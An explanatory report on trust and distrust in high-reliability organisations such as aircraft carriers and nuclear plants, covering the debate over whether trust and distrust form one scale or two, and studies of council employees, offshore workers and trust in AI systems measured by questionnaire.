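# Trust, distrust and "trust but verify": from high-reliability organisations to AI-enabled systems

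## What is a high-reliability organisation, and what do trust and distrust mean?

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) runs hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect given the hazard. The usual examples are the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres, and certain nuclear plants and power grids. In accounts of daily work in these places, crew members stake their lives on one another's work, often that of someone very young and new to the job, but they also check that work constantly instead of taking the worker's word for it. One reading is that they trust and distrust each other a great deal at the same time, and that this mixture helps to keep them safe. The maxim "trust but verify" expresses a similar idea, and people now apply it to automated systems and AI agents as well as to colleagues and rivals.

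### Why some accidents are "normal"

Research on high-reliability organisations (HROs) began partly as a reply to Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). The book argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies with two properties, which Perrow called interactive complexity and tight coupling. Perrow, a sociologist, had looked into the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which more than half of a reactor core melted. He found no coherent theory of accidents in either engineering or social science, so he set out to write one.

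A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, but an assembly line is not, because trouble at one station does not interact unexpectedly with trouble at another. A system is tightly coupled when it has little slack, so that its steps run in a fixed order, nobody can delay them or swap in a substitute, and a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A system can have one property without the other, as Perrow explained in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Perrow expected trouble in systems that are both complex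 and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants.

Three Mile Island was Perrow's model case. Four things failed, three of which had failed before, and the staff could have handled any of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made matters worse, until someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed. Perrow called such accidents normal because no amount of care can rule them out in a system like this, but he also said they are rare because so many things have to coincide. He argued that society should abandon the most dangerous systems, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and have looser connections between their parts.

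The theory applies to fewer accidents than its title suggests. Perrow attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers, and denied that any of them was a system accident. He thought most accidents come from the failure of single components and are preventable. So even someone who accepts his whole argument has reason to ask how an organisation might prevent more of them.

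Perrow also argued that any such organisation would need both central and local control, and he thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organisation to have both. Tight coupling calls for central command, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity calls for local control, because only the people close to the work can make sense of a strange combination of small failures.

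### The Berkeley studies

In 1984 the political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began to study hazardous organisations that had few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. All three were at the University of California, Berkeley. Perrow had started from an accident, whereas they started from organisations that seemed prone to fail but had not. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. An early article from the group names the company's power grid instead of the nuclear plant.

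Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) accepted that Perrow's view was well grounded, but described an apparent exception in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. An aircraft carrier launches and recovers aircraft on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons, and nearly the whole crew turns over about every forty months. As the researchers expected, the ship followed formal rules and a steep hierarchy for many purposes, but flight operations worked differently. Officers planned the next day's flying through continual argument and bargaining between units. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately on seeing something wrong, without asking a superior. Officers might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being mistaken, and they often publicly praised one for being right.

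Roberts reports that in the organisations her group studied, decisions followed rank in routine periods and moved to whoever had the relevant expertise in emergencies and when the pace of work was high. This at least partly answers Perrow's dilemma, because an organisation did not have to be centralised and decentralised at the same time if everyone knew when to switch.

Carrier crews also checked each other's work. A landing aircraft catches a cable, and four engines below deck control the braking force. If they are set for too heavy an aircraft, the force can tear out the tailhook. If they are set for too light an aircraft, the plane can roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in separate compartments set the engines by hand for each landing, crew members repeat the settings in two other places, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. By the carrier Enterprise's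 250,000th landing, in April 1987, its crews had made about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Veterans recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors across the whole US fleet in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million.

Broader figures are harder to interpret. Flight Safety Australia reports that, by the Navy's count, it lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. But the postwar Navy also introduced angled decks, a lens system to guide pilots down and radar control of the approach, and the totals are not adjusted for how much it flew.

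Researchers have never agreed on a definition of an HRO. Rochlin offered a list of criteria, which Roberts reproduces. Under these criteria, an HRO must stay reliable to be allowed to operate, and must also deliver a high level of service. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little capacity. It is reluctant to learn by trial and error, because the first error may leave no chance to try again. The public will notice and criticise any lapse almost immediately. These criteria mostly describe the demands on an organisation and set no threshold for its accident record. Researchers can therefore pick cases that already look reliable, and critics have faulted the field for doing so.

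### Five habits

In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld published the best-known summary of what these organisations do. They wanted to know how people's moment-to-moment behaviour keeps small errors from building up into a disaster. They called the resulting state of attention "collective mindfulness" and found five habits behind it.

Preoccupation with failure means that people treat every lapse and every near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not, often by luck) as evidence of how well the whole system is working. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, describes a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded all the ship's aircraft. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout from the Finnish transport agency Traficom, says that the people who run these systems "assume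 that each day will be a bad day".

Reluctance to simplify means considering several explanations of an event for longer than is comfortable. Adversarial reviews, in which colleagues look for faults in a plan or conclusion, support this practice. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists frequent reviews of this kind among the marks of an HRO. Sensitivity to operations means that some people always have an up-to-date picture of the whole operation. On the carriers, experienced crew members monitored several voice channels at once and reacted almost instantly to any departure from the expected routine. Commitment to resilience means assuming that precautions won't prevent every surprise, so teams rehearse their response, for instance by practising how to form an improvised group around an unfamiliar problem.

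The fifth habit was first called "underspecification of structures", and Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it "deference to expertise". Decisions go to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank, and anyone may raise an alarm and stop the work. On an aircraft carrier, for example, any sailor can halt flying.

Deference to expertise clearly expresses trust. An admiral's schedule depends on the judgement of a nineteen-year-old, and the organisation accepts that there will be false alarms. Resilience is also closer to trust, since managers have to let a team improvise. Preoccupation with failure and reluctance to simplify look much more like distrust. Dietterich writes that HROs treat "the absence of failure as a sign" that they are not looking hard enough, so a month without failures is grounds for suspicion. Sensitivity to operations involves both trust and distrust, because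 the listeners depend on what they hear and are also listening for mistakes.

These practices don't divide cleanly into trust and distrust. The sailor is allowed to stop the aircraft because nobody fully trusts the plan, so one rule expresses trust in a person and distrust of an operation. Much of the suspicion in the list is directed at procedures, comfortable explanations and the organisation's own run of success rather than at any particular person. Roberts describes a "buddy system" in which a second crew member watches the first, which comes closer to distrust of a colleague. Even there, the second sailor expects a mistake, and nobody thinks the first means harm. Whether expecting honest error counts as distrust depends on how we define the word.

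### Trust, distrust and reliance

Organisational researchers most often use the definition of trust from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). It defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", because the first party expects the second to do something that matters to it. This willingness must hold whether or not the first party can monitor or control the second. The paper traces judgements of trustworthiness to three qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. A person may therefore judge a colleague honest but unskilled, or the reverse.

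Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from predictability and cooperation, which resemble it. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and that is why no subordinate will risk bringing him any. The sailor with the missing tool did take that risk, which suggests that trust ran up the hierarchy as well as down it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he does not trust because he knows that a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him.

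That employee relies on his colleague without trusting him. Reliance means using or following what a person or system produces, whatever one's attitude to it. People rely on things they distrust when they have no alternative, and sometimes decline to use things they would be willing to depend on. The difference matters because observers can see reliance but have to infer trust and distrust or ask about them.

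Distrust is the more contested term. An older view places it at the bottom of the same scale as trust, so that distrusting someone means trusting them very little. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) rejected this view in *Trust and Distrust*. They defined distrust as a confident expectation that the other party will act badly, which a person can hold alongside confident positive expectations of the same party. On their view, a complete stranger would attract little trust and little distrust. In *Trust dynamics and repair*, a 2017 interview with Nicole Gillespie, Roy Lewicki said that he trusts his wife to look after their children but would not trust her to tidy his office, where she might throw out a research paper in progress. He also recalled that one reviewer thought the premise of the 1998 article was wrong, and that no data existed at the time to settle the question. In what follows,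 distrust means a confident expectation that another may act badly or fail, which shows itself in wariness and watching. This includes expecting an honest slip, though that is a mild case.

Scholars disagree about whether people can trust machines or only rely on them. The philosopher Annette Baier described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will" (quoted in Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006, *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*). A rope has no will, so a climber may be injured if it snaps but has no ground for feeling betrayed. Philosophers who reason this way conclude that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Mayer and colleagues come close to this view, since they apply their definition to parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition. Others use the word more broadly. In 1958, the psychologist Morton Deutsch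 wrote of trust in the occurrence of an event, whether a person or an impersonal agent brings it about.

The narrow usage has some merit, because talk of trusting a machine can suggest that the machine cares, but it is awkward for systems that hold responsibilities once reserved for people. In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), Dietterich proposed that an AI system working in a high-reliability team should have the power to halt operations, just as any human member has. Whoever grants that power accepts a risk because they expect the system to behave in a certain way. In this report, trust therefore means the willingness to depend on a person, organisation or system under risk because one expects it to act well. This definition leaves open whether a machine has good will, or any will.

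### Two claims to test

This background has led to two claims that people often make with more confidence than the evidence supports. One is that healthy relationships combine high trust with high distrust. For that to be true, trust and distrust must be separate enough for one person to hold both towards the same party, and people in reliable organisations must actually hold both. The combination must also explain some of the reliability that could otherwise be credited to long training, duplicate equipment or a navy's power to discipline its sailors.

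The other claim is that reviewing acceptable results and reviewing poor results are different jobs. Poor results are those that somebody flagged, complained about or could see were wrong, and reviewing them should show how known failures happened. Acceptable results raised no alarm under the criteria in use but may still contain hidden errors. Reviewing them should show which errors go unnoticed, and which suspicious conditions are present even when nothing goes wrong. Perrow complained that investigators find conditions A and B at the site of an accident and blame them, but nobody visits the plants that had A and B and no accident. He also described a chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic release and called an accident waiting to happen shortly after it.

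The carriers' records had a similar gap. The Navy did not document a wrong arresting-gear setting if someone corrected it in time. The Enterprise's million settings therefore show that the checks almost never failed with serious consequences, but not how often a listener on the net caught a mistake that would have put an aircraft in the sea.

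## Can someone trust and distrust the same party at once?

A sailor can strongly trust and strongly distrust the same shipmate only if trust and distrust are separate attitudes. If they are opposite ends of one scale, more of one means less of the other. Organisational researchers have argued about which view is right since 1998. The few direct tests give fair support to the idea that the two are separate, but very little to the idea that people often feel a lot of both.

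### Two scales instead of one

In the 1998 framework of Lewicki and colleagues, a person's trust in another party and distrust of it can each be low or high. Low trust means only that the person has no confident positive expectations of the other party, and low distrust means only that they have no confident negative ones.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had earlier argued that trust and distrust both simplify an uncertain situation, but in different ways. Someone who trusts a supplier stops thinking about certain bad outcomes, while someone who distrusts the supplier treats those outcomes as likely and prepares for them. Both know what to do next, whereas someone who neither trusts nor distrusts the supplier has yet to simplify the situation.

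Two scales give four combinations. The table below draws on a 2006 review in which Lewicki and colleagues restated the framework, and on the summary by Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014) in *Trust and distrust: Polar opposites, or independent but co-existing?*

| | Low distrust: no fear, scepticism or cynicism, and little monitoring | High distrust: fear, scepticism and cynicism, with wariness and vigilance |
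|---|---|---|
| **High trust:** hope, faith and confidence, with a readiness to take the initiative | The parties pursue shared aims and extend the relationship to new matters | Each relies on the other where experience has been good, and limits exposure where it has been bad |
| **Low trust:** no hope, faith or confidence, with passivity and hesitation | The parties are casual acquaintances with no firm reason to expect good or bad treatment | Each avoids depending on the other, and sets up controls where that is impossible |

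The 2006 review cites Paolo Mancini's field study of Italian political journalists as an example of high trust combined with high distrust. The journalists needed politicians as sources, so they built and maintained trusting relationships with them. They also assumed that a politician's information might be false and, in keeping with "trust but verify", checked it before publishing.

The example for high trust with low distrust is less clear. A farmer leaves vegetables on a roadside stand and relies on passers-by to pay for them, but he locks the cash box, bolts it to the stand and puts out only a little produce at a time. Lewicki and colleagues describe the lock and the bolts as measures of distrust, yet they place the farmer in the low-distrust group. A reader could reasonably place him with the journalists, since he trusts strangers with his vegetables but not with his money. Precautions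 alone evidently do not show which combination a relationship belongs to.

In the boldest part of their framework, Lewicki and colleagues speculated that high trust combined with high distrust might be the most common condition in working relationships that cover many matters. Colleagues usually deal with each other on a range of matters over a long time. As they meet more often and face more kinds of problems together, they collect reasons for both confidence and wariness, and neither need cancel the other. Lewicki and colleagues compared this to liking and disliking the same person. They also suggested that earlier writers had overestimated how often people trust without reservation.

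### The objection that trust is specific to a task

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who wrote the 1995 definition of trust, replied in 2007. They found "no credible evidence" that distrust is a separate concept, and wrote that it is the same thing as a complete lack of trust. If so, measuring distrust separately adds nothing. They also criticised how other researchers had made the case for two concepts. McKnight and Chervany, for example, had drawn up one model of trust and another of distrust, which according to Schoorman and his co-authors were identical except for the words "trust" and "distrust". A disposition to trust was faith in humanity, and a disposition to distrust was suspicion of humanity.

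They also explained mixed feelings. In their model, trust depends on the matter at hand, mainly because ability does. A person can be good at one task and poor at another, so it is natural to trust her with the first but not the second. They accepted that working relationships contain both trust and distrust in this sense, but thought that trusting and distrusting someone in general was unlikely and hard to sustain.

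By 2006 Lewicki's own position had come close to this. The review says that a person may trust another to do two things and distrust her to do a third, and that the proper answer to whether you trust a colleague is "to do what?" Similarly, Lewicki gave the example that he trusted his wife with the children but not with his office. None of these examples shows a person trusting and distrusting someone over the same thing.

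### One colleague under both theories

Schoorman and his co-authors used the example of a colleague who does excellent research but gives disorganised presentations. Her manager bases plans on her findings but sends somebody else to present them to senior executives.

Under the two-scale theory, the manager has strong reasons both to trust her and to be wary of her, so his trust and distrust are both high. He tries to expand the part of the relationship that works and limit the damage from the part that does not. Under the one-scale theory, he has high trust in her research and low trust in her presentations, and "distrust" means only that low trust.

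Both theories predict the same decision, and probably the same casual remarks about her. The one-scale theory records a separate reading for each task. Combining the good readings into a trust score and the bad ones into a distrust score produces the pair of scores that the two-scale theory uses. Mixed feelings about a person therefore cannot decide between the theories as long as the good and bad expectations concern different tasks.

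To separate them, an investigator would have to keep to a single task. Suppose he asks the manager only about the colleague's research. The manager says he strongly expects her results to be sound, but also strongly expects her to overstate one now and then. He acts on both, committing money based on her work while paying someone to rerun her analysis. That would be much better evidence that trust and distrust can coexist. A defender of the one-scale theory could still reply that these are two matters, her skill as a scientist and her honesty in reporting. Because a task can always be divided further, no answer could count against the theory unless the investigator fixed the task's limits before asking.

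Another test is whether trust and distrust can change separately. The colleague might take a course, after which her talks are competent but dull. If there is only one scale, the manager's trust in her as a speaker has simply risen. If there are two, he may have stopped dreading her talks without gaining any positive confidence in them. An investigator could look for events that reliably lower distrust without changing trust, or the reverse.

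The manager might also have a new colleague whom he has never heard speak. He has no confidence in her as a speaker, but no reason for alarm. If a complete lack of trust is distrust, he distrusts her as much as the shambolic speaker, which seems wrong. He would probably let her try a short talk to a friendly audience. But a one-scale theorist can avoid this result by putting a neutral point in the middle of the scale, with distrust below it and trust above. Some researchers do let trust fall below zero in this way. Evidence that people can feel neither trust nor distrust would therefore count against what Schoorman and his co-authors wrote in 2007, but not against every single-scale theory.

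Trust and distrust may also have different causes. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017), in a review of research on distrust in organisations, describe an argument by Sitkin and Roth that trust concerns whether someone does a task reliably, while distrust comes from a clash of values. On that view, the manager does not distrust the poor speaker but has little trust in her speaking. If she had fabricated a result, he would distrust her and would also suspect her expense claims and her references. Schoorman and his co-authors could account for this too, because integrity is one of the three qualities in their model, and doubts about someone's integrity affect many tasks at once.

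### What 56 council employees felt

Saunders and colleagues said they knew of no earlier study that had tried to settle the question. They studied two English local authorities that were reorganising under pressure from central government. One, which they call County, had about 4,400 employees, an excellent rating from outside inspectors and no compulsory redundancies. The other, District, had about 600 employees. It had made people redundant, and its senior managers admitted they had told staff little about what was happening.

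The researchers drew a random sample from each council, covering all levels of the hierarchy. Each participant received 49 cards, each naming a feeling, and sorted them by how they felt about the reorganisation. Two cards read "trusting" and "distrustful". Others came from the 1998 framework, such as "hopeful", "cynical" and "vigilant". A further 35 named unrelated feelings, which helped to hide the purpose of the exercise, and nobody mentioned trust beforehand. Participants first removed the cards for feelings they did not have. From the rest, they picked out the feelings they felt strongly, and then the three they felt most strongly. They then explained their choices in an interview of about an hour.

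The interviews also showed that eight of the original 64 participants had been thinking of more than one party. One, for example, doubted his line manager's honesty but complained separately that the organisation did not care about him. The researchers excluded these eight because trusting one party while distrusting another does not test the theory. The remaining 56 sorted the two main cards as follows.

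| | Not distrustful | Distrustful to some extent | Strongly distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongly trusting** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Trusting to some extent** | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| **Not trusting** | 11 | 11 | 7 |

None of the 56 participants reported both strong trust and strong distrust, and 44 felt one and not the other, as the one-scale theory predicts. This result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that strong trust with strong distrust is the most common combination at work. Even if only one employee in ten felt both strongly, a random sample of 56 would include none of them only about three times in a thousand.

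Only one person, a manager at District, felt both trust and distrust to some extent. She trusted the council because it had treated people fairly and kept redundancies down, but distrusted it because information sometimes came out late. If the reorganisation counts as one matter, she both trusted and distrusted the council over it, but if job cuts and communication are separate matters, her answers fit the one-scale theory just as well. Saunders and colleagues said they could not decide between these readings from one case.

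The study is an imperfect test of the 1998 guess. Having a single card for each attitude encourages people to sum up a whole relationship, and some may have thought it inconsistent to keep both cards. Lewicki and colleagues had expected the mixture to be most common among senior staff, but only five of the 56 participants were senior managers. All the participants did non-manual work and were reacting to a reorganisation that threatened some of their jobs. A flight-deck crew might sort the cards differently.

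The results gave more support to the idea that trust and distrust are separate. Eleven people felt neither trust nor distrust. Seven of them were hopeful and seven were confident. One expected either to get a better job out of the reorganisation or to leave with a pension, and was content with both prospects. In the interviews, people who felt distrust tended to cite unfair or dishonest treatment, while those who only lacked trust more often cited incompetent leadership. There were exceptions, but this pattern is close to the distinction Sitkin and Roth had drawn.

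The other cards supported the framework unevenly. None of the 26 people who felt trust without distrust said they were fearful, and nearly all were hopeful, confident and willing to take the initiative. Among the 18 who felt distrust without trust, 14 were cynical and 15 were "wary and watchful", but only five were fearful, and half the group still felt hopeful. Many participants had no strong feelings of either kind, so Saunders and colleagues suggested three levels for each attitude instead of two.

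Twenty of the 26 trusting participants said they felt vigilant, compared with 10 of the 18 distrustful ones, although the framework treats vigilance as a sign of distrust. A professional at County said she watched the organisation for opportunities to advance her work, not to protect herself. A technician said of his colleagues: "I do trust, but I hold a little back just to make sure." This reminded Saunders and colleagues of the proverb "trust but verify". But these participants had reported trust and no distrust, so they are not examples of the combined trust and distrust that the journalists illustrate. Vigilance seems to be different from wariness, and only wariness was clearly more common among the distrustful.

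### Further evidence that the two differ

A few other studies have similar findings. In a survey of 583 employees, the public relations researcher Shen found that trust and distrust were distinct parts of people's relationship with their employer. Shen's example of an employee who trusts management in some respects and distrusts it in others again fits both theories.

In *Trust dynamics and repair*, her interview with Lewicki, Nicole Gillespie summarised a study of identical and fraternal twins by Reimann, Schilke and Cook. The researchers found that the disposition to trust is partly inherited, while upbringing better explains the disposition to distrust. If that holds, the two dispositions can hardly be one trait. However, the finding concerns how people approach others in general, not how they feel about a particular colleague.

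Lewicki told Gillespie in 2017 that very few studies had measured trust and distrust together. He said researchers still lacked a good way to track the two over time, so they could not tell when trust and distrust moved together or when one overrode the other.

### A questionnaire about AI

The largest of these tests concerns machines. In 2000 Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire on trust in automation, which is now the one researchers use most often to study trust in AI. People rate each of its twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements are favourable to the system and five are unfavourable. In the original work, ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfectly negatively correlated (about −0.95), and the questionnaire's designers concluded that trust and distrust were opposites. Many researchers have since reversed the five unfavourable ratings and averaged all twelve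 into one score.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) asked whether that is legitimate in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each participant saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing car approached a pedestrian crossing without appearing to slow down for someone who wanted to cross. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers, for example that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video.

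The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a hypothesis about what underlies a set of answers. If a single attitude drives all twelve ratings, it should fully explain why they rise and fall together. If the five unfavourable ratings still move together after the analyst has allowed for that attitude, something else is probably influencing them.

A model with a single factor fitted the answers poorly. Using separate factors for trust and distrust made the fit much better, but still not especially good. The score rose from 0.887 to 0.952 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and the researchers wanted at least 0.95. A measure of the remaining error fell from 0.157 to 0.103, still well above their limit of 0.06. Two earlier studies, one of them led by Perrig, had also found two factors, but they used the same twelve statements.

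Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but well short of −1. Part of this correlation comes from the design, because half of the ratings were of systems that had just failed. The size of the difference between good and bad systems implies a correlation nearer −0.5 among people who saw the same kind of system. Some people could therefore have scored high on both, but the average scores show no sign of this. People gave the good chatbot 4.6 for trust and 2.3 for distrust after watching it, and the bad one 2.0 and 4.8. The results for the car were similar.

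Even if trust and distrust form two separate factors, people may rarely feel both strongly at once. Similarly, reading and arithmetic scores may form separate factors even if hardly anyone is excellent at both. Scharowski and colleagues found that a single score could not stand in for all twelve ratings, but they did not test whether people commonly feel strong trust and strong distrust together.

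The second factor could also come from the wording of the questionnaire. All the statements about trust were favourable and all those about distrust were unfavourable, so the analysis cannot separate the attitude from the wording. Some people misread negative statements or pay less attention to them. Others tend to choose high numbers regardless of the statement. Either habit makes the unfavourable ratings resemble one another for reasons unrelated to distrust, which may then produce a second factor in the analysis. This has happened with questionnaires about how easy software is to use and how attractive websites are, and researchers argued against treating the extra factor as real.

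Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that the usability and website researchers had no theory that called for a second factor, whereas many writers, including Luhmann and Lewicki, had given reasons to separate distrust from trust. This is a sensible defence of reporting two scores. It does little to show whether the theory is true, because it uses the theory to interpret the data that might otherwise have tested it. They also say that their study is not the final verdict.

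They also point out that trust scores correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings, while distrust scores correlated at −0.17. If distrust were simply trust reversed, the two correlations should have been equal and opposite. The same habit could explain this difference, although it looks like better evidence. People who choose high numbers on every questionnaire push all such correlations upwards. Adding 0.1 to a symmetrical pair of 0.3 and −0.3 gives 0.4 and −0.2, close to the reported figures.

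A better questionnaire would include both favourably and unfavourably worded questions about each attitude. It might include an unfavourable question about trust, such as whether people would hesitate to depend on a system, and a favourable one about distrust, such as whether they feel safe from harm by it. If the answers still grouped by attitude instead of wording, a wording artefact would no longer be a good explanation. As a further check, Scharowski and colleagues propose looking at behaviour, by testing whether high distrust predicts people's reliance on a system better than low trust does.

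Even without a settled theory, keeping trust and distrust scores separate is useful in practice, because a low average score may come from someone who has watched a chatbot fail or from someone who has never used one. The first person has reason to avoid it, while the second mostly needs information. Scharowski and colleagues describe a third user, who lets a chatbot write poems but always checks the scientific references it supplies. They place this user in the high-trust, high-distrust group, which they consider the best group to be in. One could equally describe this user's trust as calibrated, high for poems and low for references, which requires no second scale.

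### Distrust as part of a job

An organisation can divide trust and distrust between people, so that no one person has to feel both. For example, an accountant can trust a colleague's figures because someone else has the job of questioning them. Guo and colleagues note that organisations often build distrust into particular jobs, such as auditor or quality inspector, and into rules, such as penalties for specific breaches. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1957 that such structures can help an organisation act more rationally than its individual members.

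The person who doubts may not feel any distrust either. Guo and colleagues separate distrust as a belief from distrust as behaviour, and suggest that the belief is necessary for the behaviour but does not always lead to it. Even the first claim is doubtful, because the vigilant council employees kept watch without believing that anyone meant them harm. Similarly, an auditor can examine every account without thinking badly of the people who keep them.

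An organisation could therefore combine heavy reliance with constant checking, even if nobody in it felt high trust and high distrust towards the same person. The carrier crew members who repeated the arresting-gear settings from other compartments did this kind of checking. An observer could count their checks, but would have to ask them whether they distrusted the sailor at the engine.

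## Do reliable organisations combine high trust with high distrust?

Researchers who spent months inside reliable organisations saw people constantly depend on one another and check one another's work, but recorded much less about what those people felt. Their accounts are more useful alongside a smaller group of studies in which workers in hazardous jobs said whom they trusted and distrusted.

### Colleagues who watch each other

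On the carriers that Rochlin and colleagues studied, fairly junior officers made crucial decisions in the Combat Direction Center, where the crew directs combat. Senior officers oversaw them even in calm periods, and several other people were "just watching", which meant keeping track of each other's jobs. A ship at sea cannot take on extra staff, so most officers know several jobs besides their own, and a watcher who sees a colleague falter can take over.

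Carrier crews spent their days "under the critical eyes of others", which people in an ordinary workplace might resent. According to Rochlin and colleagues, the crews regarded this scrutiny as cooperation because the task came first. Even in the daily bargaining over flight plans, the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a rival. They thought this was partly because officers of the same rank all benefited when the unit did well. People who behaved this way probably did not suspect each other's motives.

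In 1993 Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts used the idea of a "collective mind" to try to explain how a flight-deck crew coordinates its work. They defined it as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system", as quoted in Psych Safety's *Collective Mind in Organizations*. To act heedfully is to act with care and attention, keeping the rest of the operation in mind. A sailor who chains down an aircraft, for example, also thinks about who will have to move it next. He has to count on others to do their part and notice when they don't.

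Weick also reports that he and Roberts found that people who avoid accidents have a rule never to get into anything without making sure of a way out. A pilot landing on an aircraft carrier, for example, depends completely on the sailors who set the arresting gear. He still goes to full power as he touches down, so that he can take off again if his hook misses every cable, and nobody on the ship takes this as an insult.

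Paul Schulman, a political scientist, belonged to a team that studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant for six months from the autumn of 1989. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) reports the team's finding that about 125 people on the site worked in inspection, review and similar jobs, equal to more than a tenth of the production workforce. One group inspected critical maintenance work, another audited the inspectors, and a third could review anything it thought necessary. The groups reported to at least four different levels of management, some of them 200 miles away in San Francisco, which made it hard for any one manager to withhold bad news.

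Some of these groups competed to find serious errors. Each tended to think itself slightly more competent than the others, and mildly suspected that the groups above it understood daily operations less well. But they also saw themselves as consultants to the people they inspected, and groups that gave useful help had better relations and easier access. This mild suspicion about competence is the closest thing in the fieldwork to distrust between colleagues.

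Relations with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were more tense. A manager in charge of radiation safety told the researchers that NRC inspectors arrived expecting a cover-up, so he handed them a list of the plant's four or five worst problems and asked them to tell him if his solutions weren't working. The NRC had only two professionals permanently on a site where as many as 2,000 people worked, so it relied on the plant to report its own faults. It could punish the plant much more severely for a fault its inspectors found first. In one case, it imposed a substantial fine over a small error in a drawing filed seven years earlier and insisted on a review of every engineering drawing.

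The NRC did depend on a plant that some of its inspectors apparently expected to hide things. But it could also halt reactors that each earned $2.4 million a day, and the plant was candid partly because of that power. La Porte and Thomas thought the threat had become mostly a background concern, and warned against overlooking the staff's professional pride. This still looks more like reliance backed by penalties than like trust.

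In a later essay, Schulman (2021) includes a loss of trust and cooperation between departments among the conditions that tend to come before an accident, along with excessive temperatures and a noisy control room. Managers of reliable organisations look for such conditions and try to correct them early. Schulman also describes a maintenance manager at a nuclear plant who, after revising a procedure with his supervisors, told them how to present it to their crews: "Don't let them think we've thought of everything." The manager wanted the crews to doubt the procedure and the technology, which is different from doubting each other.

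### Doubting the system

Safety researchers have two names for this kind of doubt. Andrew Hale used the term "creative mistrust" in 2000, which the safety writer Dom Cooper describes as a healthy scepticism about an organisation's system for controlling risk. People with it keep looking for new problems, and for old problems in new forms. "Chronic unease", a term from the psychologist James Reason, is a lasting worry that the controls may not be good enough. In 2014 Fruhen, Flin and McLeod divided it into five attributes they considered useful in managers: vigilance, pessimism, a tendency to worry, flexible thinking and the ability to imagine what could go wrong.

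Neither attitude requires a low opinion of one's colleagues. Suppose a technician reports that he has repaired a pump. A supervisor with chronic unease wonders whether the technician's test would have revealed a second fault. A supervisor who suspects his motives wonders whether he did the repair at all. Both may send someone to look at the pump, so an observer could easily confuse them. The difference is likely to show later, when the technician has doubts about another job, because he has good reason to share them with the first supervisor but hide them from the second.

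Both supervisors are distrustful, but the first trusts the technician and distrusts the test. Because her trust and distrust are directed at different things, the dispute over whether trust and distrust lie on one scale or two hardly affects her case. An organisation full of such people could have a great deal of both trust and distrust.

It is less clear how much these attitudes contribute to safety. Much of the thinking behind chronic unease comes from studies of HROs, so it isn't independent evidence of why HROs do well. Traficom notes that people in reliable organisations "worry chronically" about hidden errors, but that this "is not an easy state to sustain". Years without an accident presumably make it harder.

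### What workers in hazardous jobs reported

In 2006 the journal *Risk Analysis* published a special issue on trust and safety. Its editors, Conchie, Donald and Taylor (2006), wrote in *Trust* that researchers still understood little about how trust shapes safety, and described some of the links in the issue as "often counterintuitive".

The study most directly about distrust is Conchie and Donald's *The role of distrust in offshore safety performance* (2006), which surveyed 203 offshore gas workers in the UK. It asked how far they trusted and distrusted their workmates, supervisors, offshore managers, contractors and the operating company. The study used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each attitude, to find which attitudes best predicted safety performance. Attitudes towards offshore managers were the strongest predictor across the industry, while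 attitudes towards contractors and workmates were the strongest on individual installations. Measures of distrust predicted safety performance better than measures of trust.

This last result doesn't show that distrust makes people safer, although Cooper cites it in a passage about the benefits of distrust. If the most distrustful workers had the worst safety records, their distrust would predict safety just as well as if they had the best. Conchie and Donald concluded, more cautiously, that safety professionals should pay more attention to distrust and focus on attitudes towards particular groups. The result also gives some support to measuring distrust separately.

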